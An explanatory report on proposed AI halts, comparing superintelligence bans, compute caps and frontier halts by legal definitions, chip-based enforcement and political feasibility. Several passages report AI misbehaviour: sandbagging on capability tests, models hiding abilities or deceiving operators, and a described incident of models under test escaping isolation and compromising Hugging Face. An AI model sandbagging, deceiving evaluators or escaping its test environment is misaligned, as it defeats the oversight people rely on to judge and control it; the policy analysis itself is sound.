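# How the breadth of a proposed AI halt changes its political feasibility

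## The four kinds of halt and what makes one politically feasible

An AI halt is a binding rule that stops some class of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Calls for one spread after 2023, when thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. By late 2026 the proposals included a bill in the US Congress and a draft treaty for the United States and China. Most of the people who wrote them fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They disagree about a halt's breadth, meaning how much AI development it should forbid.

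People often assume that a narrow halt is easier to win than a broad one because it threatens fewer companies and products. Even if they are right, a narrow halt may be harder to enforce and may leave more of the danger in place. Narrowing a halt is therefore worthwhile only if any gain in the chance of adoption outweighs any loss in enforceability and risk reduction.

### What each halt forbids

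A superintelligence-only prohibition bans building superintelligence and leaves all other AI development legal. The main American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw such systems permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, whatever the resulting model can do. Smaller runs and the use of existing models stay legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty that prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

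A capability pause applies once a model passes a set level on tests of what it can do, and allows development below that level to continue. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This is not yet a halt in the strict sense, because it relies on agreement among companies and, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out, names neither a verifier nor a penalty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a similar test in law. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his outline for legislation would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards.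 Amodei does not call this a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but a developer without the required safeguards would still have to stop.

A frontier halt forbids developing models more advanced than today's best but lets people keep using existing ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents a US version as the simplest of four options. Companies would temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including those they keep for internal use. One way to enforce this would be to make them spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models) for outside customers, so they could keep earning revenue but not train models. The group regards the halt as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can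 resume.

### Frontier models, training compute and chips

A frontier model usually means one of the most advanced models of its day. Legislation requires a more precise definition, and participants in a 2023 debate on pausing AI suggested a fixed threshold that would cover any model trained with more computing power than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. However, developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a model just below the threshold can eventually do what only the largest models once could.

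Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts its training data well. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. As a rule of thumb, a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the draft treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10²⁴. Their cap would forbid anyone to train models like these again, whereas a halt on models better than today's best would not. Whether a compute cap is narrower than a frontier halt therefore depends on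 how high the cap is set.

A developer can estimate FLOP before a run begins, but a capability evaluation needs a model to test. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as programming problems or attempts to break into a computer, and score the results. The score reflects what people worry about more directly than a count of operations does, but it arrives later and is easier to manipulate. A company could train its model to underperform on the tests, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI.

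Controlling advanced chips is the most promising way to enforce a halt because few companies can make them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, points to the supply chain's dependence on firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of power. The draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Running at half that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

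Algorithms have no comparable bottleneck. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, since experiments need chips too, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. The draft treaty therefore restricts both training and research on algorithms.

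### Stated aim and operative rule

The stated aim of a halt, meaning the outcome it is meant to prevent, can differ from its operative rule, the test that an inspector or a court would apply. The draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, but its inspectors would count chips and FLOP. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty even if the resulting model were worse than one already on sale.

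The gap between a proposal's aim and its rule matters politically because different people react to each. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way such a prohibition could work in practice. Signatures on the statement are much stronger evidence of support for the aim than for a rule that outlaws training runs smaller than those many companies have already completed. Those companies will judge the proposal by what the rule prohibits.

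The AI Futures Project's stopgap, a frontier halt, shows the same gap between a rule and its aim. It aims to stop capabilities from advancing, but a company that had to devote every chip to outside customers could not run safety experiments either. The group would like to allow safety research, but doubts that a regulator could reliably tell it from capabilities research. Under the group's preferred long-term rule, companies would have to keep the existential risk from their work below a limit, perhaps 1 per cent a month, as estimated by independent assessors. This rule fits its aim closely, but it depends on judgement, and the group warns that it would be more exposed to company pressure and to a government's incompetence or malice.

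### How long a halt lasts

The breadth of a halt also includes how long it lasts. Some halts have a fixed term. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The halt in the draft treaty is conditional and would last until the dangers had passed. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The halt in the Sanders–Casar bill is permanent.

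A halt can be narrow in scope without being short. The bill permanently forbids the smallest class of systems, while the AI Futures Project's frontier halt stops far more work, but only temporarily. A conditional halt can fall almost anywhere from narrow to broad, depending on how strict its condition is. Carlsmith objects to requiring something close to formal proof of safety, because each year of delay also carries other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that safe superintelligence might reduce.

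Early arguments over a pause were mostly about time. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a debate among people worried about AI risk, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. There was some agreement on the object of a pause, namely frontier models, with smaller models either free or under a regulator. Alexander found five positions:

- A simple pause would stop work for six months or so, starting at once. This was the request of the 2023 open letter, and the organisers could find nobody to defend it. Critics expected chips to go on improving during the pause, so that capabilities would leap when it ended.
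- A surgical pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to study, and would last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals.
- A regulatory pause would last until a government had set up an agency to test and approve new frontier models.
- A total stop would have no planned end. Its supporters feared that advanced AI could deceive a regulator, or do harm even while under test.
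- The last camp wanted no pause at all.

The regulatory pause is an earlier form of today's capability pause, and the total stop is an earlier form of the frontier halt. None of the five is a ban on superintelligence alone.

### Adoption, agreement and survival

A halt's political feasibility is the chance that the governments whose agreement is needed will adopt it and keep it in force. It has three parts, and a proposal can do well on one and badly on another.

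Most proposals start with domestic adoption. National governments already have the institutions for this, since regulators demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose limits on American companies today with little preparation. Governments lack the will to do so, which Carlsmith calls the "first and most central bottleneck". He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreement, but fairly pessimistic about both.

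Agreement between rival states, above all the United States and China, is harder. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Some opposition to a halt is opposition to halting alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects he would not.

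Whether rivals can agree to a halt depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which believes that the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival is racing, it is better to race. But if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the power gained might well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on what each country expects of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Carlsmith acknowledges that the case for mutual restraint fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

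A halt that lets some frontier work proceed complicates this bargain, because somebody has to approve that work. An international body could hardly judge an American safety case without seeing American trade secrets, which might then reach China. A halt on all frontier work avoids this problem, but Carlsmith also thinks a regime is less likely to be adopted if it has no serious plan for approving safe work or allowing harmless uses.

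The third part is whether the halt lasts. A new leader may withdraw, and countries inside the agreement come under pressure to resume as those outside catch up. The danger grows when breakout time is short. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the halt would need to build what the halt forbade. Scher and colleagues accept some of this danger by letting countries keep existing chips under monitoring. They think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the chips and their supply chain. A halt can also outlast its purpose. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that supposedly temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, which is a concern for anyone who would accept only a short one.

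Enforceability, or how reliably someone would detect and stop violations of a halt, is separate from political feasibility. A legislature might pass a ban on superintelligence by a wide margin and have no way to tell when a company was about to break it. Feasibility and enforceability need separate estimates, though they influence each other because, as Carlsmith observes, people who foresee that a regime will fail are less likely to set it up. If narrowing a halt doubled its chance of adoption and halved the chance of catching a violator, the two effects would roughly cancel, and any danger that the narrower rule left lawful would be a net loss.

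## Prohibiting superintelligence only

A ban on superintelligence alone would take no existing product off the market, provided that none counts as superintelligence. Companies could keep selling and improving chatbots and coding tools, and armed forces could keep buying AI. The ban would affect only systems that nobody has built yet, which have no customers to defend them. Supporters can also oppose superintelligence without opposing AI. When Casar presented his bill with Sanders in September 2026, he stressed that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

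A law that bans only superintelligence needs a definition that exempts today's products but lets officials act before anyone has built a superintelligence. Drafters have struggled to write one that does both, and the bills now before legislators in Washington and London add wider rules to the ban.

### The case for a narrow ban

ControlAI, a non-profit, is the leading campaigner for a worldwide government ban on superintelligence alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, distinguishes superintelligence from AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. By superintelligence he means swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. ControlAI has given congressional offices in both parties a draft bill that would forbid superintelligence and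 let work on other AI continue.

Miotti argues for prohibition over delay because he sees no technical way to keep control of superintelligent systems. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, he wrote that developers grow AI systems from data without understanding the result, and that research on controlling AI is falling far behind its capabilities. Even if one company solved the problem, another could go ahead without the solution, so he thinks slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. His conclusion follows only if safety research would still be unfinished when the delay ended, and a delay could give it time to catch up.

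His argument about national interest matters more for feasibility. He writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. A government that accepted this would lose nothing it wanted by agreeing to a ban. However, a government that expected to control superintelligence would see it as an enormous military advantage. President Trump seems to take the second view. Roll Call reported that he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

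Miotti proposes that a coalition of countries ban superintelligence at home and deter others with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, without creating a global regulator. He argues that they could find violators because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres that are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Miotti warns that this method may stop working within a few years as algorithms and chips improve.

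A more immediate limitation of the method is that satellite images show the size of a project and chip records show who owns the hardware, but neither shows what a model will be able to do. The same building could be used to train a superintelligence or a better coding assistant. To enforce a ban on superintelligence while permitting coding assistants, inspectors would have to examine the models themselves, and they would need a definition of superintelligence to apply.

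### Comparing the legal definitions

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 with a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which gave two alternative tests for superintelligence. A system would count if it showed, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

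The wording had tightened by the time Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. Their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) similarly cites the bill text as describing a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard uses the word "surpasses". The second test still includes the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, but the release now mentions only overthrowing the government, not undermining it.

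These changes could decide whether the ban covers a model already on sale. Suppose evaluators compare a model with people on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats them at 40, equals them at 20 and does worse at 40. The wording of 3 September covers the model because it matches or exceeds human performance in 60 areas, which is surely a broad range. The later wording does not cover it, because it exceeds human performance in fewer than half.

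The word "match" also lowers the bar from superintelligence to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would equal human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, the first version of the definition would have banned a model released that same day. A prosecutor could also have used the clause on easy modification, because developers can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, or give it better tools and more time to work, and the altered model may do things that the released version cannot. The press release for the introduced bill does not repeat that clause.

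The software blogger Kunal Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that no current model meets the definition, because even the best ones fail at tasks that a competent intern can handle. This evidence is not conclusive, since a system could fail at some of an intern's tasks and still outperform people in most domains. The answer also depends on which people the system is compared with. A model may equal the average adult at most written work and trail a specialist in every field, and the sponsors' summary and press release do not settle which comparison applies. The bill as introduced probably does not cover today's models, but a court would need an agreed list of domains and a human standard for each to be sure.

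Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already defined superintelligence more strictly in S. 2938, a bill of September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires three characteristics at once:

- The AI can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
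- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, with grave risks to humanity.

A system that outperformed every scientist but only answered questions, and never acted on its own, would fail the first requirement. However, the definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to meet all three requirements, so it may still include many of these question-answering systems. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" also loosen the third requirement, since a credible possibility is enough to meet it. These details have little effect because S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence. It would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy testing programme, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition to identify what to look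 for and report to Congress.

The British bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state rather than by a comparison with people. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 from a text that ControlAI had drafted. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities in the exercise of their functions. This is much closer to what the drafters fear than a comparison across domains. But a specialised hacking system with no general intelligence could also circumvent the authorities. In his Persuasion essay, Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency,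 who said that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. A model that could do the same to British systems might fall under the bill, even though few people would call it superintelligent.

| Text | Comparison with human ability | Other tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
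| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Exceeds people across most domains | Or can destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks | And works autonomously for long periods, and could plausibly modify itself out of human control | Testing and reports to Congress |
| Sobel's bill | None in the quoted definition | Can seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities | Ban with criminal offences |

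The public may also come to understand "superintelligence" more broadly. Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Courts would still apply a statute's own definition, but if the new usage spreads, voters could take a promise to ban superintelligence as a promise to ban AI, and prohibiting only superintelligence would then lose much of its appeal.

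### The trigger problem

Even a perfect definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply before a training run. A developer can forecast roughly how well the model will predict text, but not whether it will outperform people in most domains or be able to overthrow a government. Ganglani describes enforcement at this stage as a forecasting problem. To stop the run, a regulator would have to prove that a model that did not yet exist would meet the definition, and the company might predict that it would fall short.

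Officials could test intermediate versions during the run and the finished model afterwards. The evidence would be better by then, but if the finished model tested positive, the company would already have built what the law forbids. Sanders and Casar plan for this by including among their new agency's duties to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Destruction might work if the model had only just passed the legal threshold and was still under control. It is a poor safeguard against a system that could disempower humanity, which is what the second test describes.

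Testing can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Those models were not superintelligent. A more capable model might escape during a test of whether it was legal, or hide its abilities and pass. The incidents that S. 2938 lists to test for include the second possibility, AI systems that deceive their operators about what they can do.

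Miotti's definition makes the problem worse. If superintelligence means AI that no human can control, the conclusive test is to try to control it and fail. The same applies to the bill's announcement, in which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". That description arguably already fits the models that attacked Hugging Face. A ban on uncontrollable AI could take effect too early or too late, depending on how much loss of control counts.

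Criminal law can act before the harm is complete. The Sanders–Casar proposal, according to its summary, would also punish attempts to violate or circumvent the ban. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning a court would permanently dissolve it, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. According to The Standard, the prison term applies to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Prosecutors would therefore not always have to show that a developer meant to build superintelligence. It might be enough to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead.

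Prosecutors could most easily charge a company with attempting to build superintelligence if it had announced that goal. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". Under the ban, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably stop such statements. The company could then describe the same training runs as work on scientific assistants, and prosecutors would again have to argue about what the model would be able to do.

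### Are vague definitions good enough?

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, objects in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) to bans on whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that a law that defines the offence by its final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The Sanders–Casar bill's test is whether a system has the ability to destroy humanity, which someone could try to prove in advance. But the proof would consist of disputed predictions, so Hernandez's objection still holds in practice.

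Hernandez proposes forbidding the steps that lead to the outcome. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was, and by her account an American exporter who ships restricted software without a licence breaks the law whatever the intent. For AI, she would define a set of precursor capabilities and hold developers strictly liable for them, without proof of intent or carelessness. As illustrations, she lists the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically.

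Her model of precision is nuclear arms control, where inspectors work with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Deception has no comparable unit, so AI precursors would need tests that produce a definite answer, and those tests could be run only once a model exists. Still, if a model learns to copy itself before it can overpower a government, a test for copying would give an earlier warning, while people can still act on it.

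Hernandez was partly answering a writer who posts as TsviBT, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem at all, since the legal system uses them constantly. Whether a killing is murder, for instance, depends on what the killer intended and believed, which no court can observe directly. TsviBT also argued that a ban does not have to be impossible to evade. Researchers generally want to publish their ideas and feel that society approves of their work, and a law against AGI research would make both harder. It would also give investigators a mandate to look into suspicious projects, even if they ended up charging someone with a lesser offence. TsviBT accepted that the definition would be hard to write, because a company could claim that its system was good at thinking but bad at acting.

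Hernandez replies that society can absorb a mistaken verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. She also expects an AGI ban to copy the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to market or use certain systems but lets them build those systems internally. The Act relies mainly on fines, and she expects companies to treat these as a business expense and stay just within the letter of the law, as multinationals do when they avoid tax. She thinks a ban that companies could avoid 80 per cent of the time would be useless.

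TsviBT and Hernandez disagree partly about what a ban is for. TsviBT wants to discourage research, and a vague law can do that among people who work openly and care about their reputations. Hernandez wants to make sure nobody builds the system, and vague disapproval would have little effect on a secret government project or a company in a country without a ban. Similarly, when the United States made it illegal to export software with strong encryption, the software spread abroad anyway.

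The Sanders–Casar bill weakens one of Hernandez's premises, because its penalties are too severe to treat as a business expense. Ganglani contrasts them with the AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. If a violation could bring a long prison sentence, a cautious lawyer would tell a company to stay well away from an uncertain boundary. That helps TsviBT's case, but it also makes the ban broader in practice, since companies would abandon lawful projects that a prosecutor might misjudge. Severe penalties also make a vague definition more open to legal challenge, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids.

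### How the ban acquires a wider rule

The Sanders–Casar bill adopts something like Hernandez's remedy. According to Roll Call, it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. On a press call, Casar emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Accounts differ on how strict these provisions are. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, while The Standard reports restrictions on systems that could help create superintelligence. Sobel's bill would also monitor and curtail precursors.

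Including precursors brings the rule closer to existing products. Ganglani points out that self-improvement comes in degrees. Software that automatically searches for better training settings is a weak form of it, and a coding assistant that writes tests and revises its own work goes a little further. Deception is also a matter of degree, and current models sometimes mislead their users. The sponsors claim that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can create viruses never seen before. If that is true and the bill bans those capacities outright, it bans some models that companies have already built. The department could avoid this by setting high thresholds, but those thresholds, rather than the definition of superintelligence, would then largely determine what the ban covered.

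The second addition is a pause on all advanced AI, which the bill defines as systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training a finished model) a covered system during the pause, and from deploying one that was not yet on the market. Products already on the market could apparently stay there, but the ban on fine-tuning would seem to stop developers from improving them or training away a newly discovered flaw.

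A limit on computing power avoids the trigger problem because a company knows how large its training run will be before it starts. Hernandez predicted that policymakers would turn to computing power if nobody gave them a better definition. She thought it was a blunt measure that companies would learn to get around.

The pause would begin at once and last, with no fixed end date, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who left its posts empty, could prolong the pause indefinitely. An administration hostile to regulation might instead staff the department quickly and write weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.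 The permanent ban on superintelligence would then be the last stage of a licensing system for all large models.

In its first months, therefore, the Sanders–Casar bill would work mainly as a compute cap. A company planning an ordinary successor to its best model would have to stop, even if nobody thought the successor would be superintelligent. Miotti has promised that other AI development would continue under ControlAI's own American draft. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, that would be true of smaller models and the use of existing ones, but not of the products on which the leading companies expect to compete next. ControlAI would face the same choice with its draft, between waiting for proof and restricting work that might turn out to be harmless.

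How much wider the rule has to be depends on how predictable progress is. To prevent superintelligence, regulators must stop development early enough to leave a margin at least as large as the biggest gain that one training run or round of self-improvement might produce. If each model is only slightly better than the last and tests reliably measure the improvement, regulators could let companies get quite close to superintelligence, and most commercial AI would be unaffected. The margin has to grow if abilities can jump or if models can hide them. If regulators had no reliable way to bound the next gain, they could not safely approve any model more advanced than today's best, and a ban on superintelligence alone would require a frontier halt.

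## Capping the computing power used in training

A compute cap avoids the trigger problem because a developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit the number of operations because it can be measured. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would never have to apply that definition. Under the agreement, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

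A cap on training compute is much easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence alone. It is also broader, because it covers many harmless models, and a lower cap covers more of them. A cap fails unless governments know where the chips are and what their owners do with them, and it weakens as training methods improve. Fixing those problems means regulating chipmakers, universities and armed forces, many of which would have had little reason to oppose the limit itself.

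### The limits on training

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also prohibits further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations. This separate limit is included because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not realistically stop people from using the released models, but they could prevent large improvements to them.

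To get approval for a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to disclose its code, its training data and the expected number of operations. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to agree to the run in writing. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. A university in either country that wanted to train a mid-sized model would therefore need the consent of an official from the other.

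The agency could also make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations. Generous exceptions would narrow the halt without changing that threshold. The United States and China would initially form the council that oversees the agency, and either could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the agency's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

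### How the number sets the breadth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. By these estimates, a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would have ruled out both models, while a cap of 10²⁶ would have ruled out only Grok 4. The first count in the table comes from Scher and colleagues and the others from Epoch AI.

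| Cap (operations) | Models above the cap in mid-2025 | Examples that nobody could train again |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, GPT-4, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁵ | At least 33 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁶ | A few | Grok-3, Grok 4 |

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would constrain only the few companies working at the largest scale, and would still let them train a model with almost five times the computing power used for GPT-4. A cap of 10²⁵, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, would prevent anyone from repeating the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The draft agreement's cap, the lowest of the three, would stop most of the industry's work on general-purpose models.

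Governments have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. The draft agreement is less strict in one respect, since companies could keep and sell their existing models. That would limit the losses of today's leading companies, but it would be harder on newcomers, who could never train a rival to those models, and on countries that had not yet built any.

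The same cap also becomes broader the longer governments take to adopt it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. When Grok 4 appeared, a cap of 10²⁶ was a fifth of the largest known run, and after another year of growth at that rate it would be a twenty-fifth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure could plausibly range from 10 to 80, depending mostly on investment. The cap would probably affect many more companies at the end of a three-year legislative debate than at the beginning.

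These figures are rough, because many companies do not publish the size of their training runs. In such cases Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's test scores. When it checked this method against models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It is unclear, for example, whether Inflection-2.5 would have been legal under a cap of 10²⁵. Its developer reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's computing power, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ and below the cap, but Epoch AI lists it at 10²⁵ because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. To settle such a case, inspectors would need the developer's records and some way to check them against the chips.

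Regulators could also cap the speed of a computing cluster instead of the total number of operations in a training run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare the possible measures as part of a plan for what they call a Compute Pause Button. They note that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ operations for a run, or 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. The second figure is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. The two limits are far from equivalent, because a cluster at the speed limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak, could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

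Al Ramiah and colleagues consider both measures clear enough to trigger a pause. Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but these vary too much between systems to be the main test, so the researchers reserve them for secondary checks. The researchers also reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of.

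### Why a cap needs control of chips

Sixteen hidden H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume the chips are busier and use faster, less precise arithmetic. Either way, few people would attempt a run that long. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take a month.

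This is why the draft agreement limits undeclared clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, place it in a declared facility and register it. Big data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters above the limit might have to move to a shared site, where their owners could still use them remotely.

A higher cap would allow a looser limit on cluster size. With the same five-year margin, a cap of 10²⁵ would require inspectors to find clusters of more than 160 H100s, and a cap of 10²⁶ only those of more than 1,600. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A narrower halt is therefore easier to enforce in this respect, and it would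 disturb fewer laboratories and small businesses. But it would also allow much larger training runs, and a cap of 10²⁶ would not prevent a dangerous model if 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be enough to train one.

The paper's timetable shows how hard small clusters are to monitor. Inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take about two years, despite the 120-day deadline. Inspectors would be watching most of the world's AI chips almost immediately, because those chips are in a few large facilities, but a secret training run depends on the number of chips that are missing, not their share of the total. According to the paper, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

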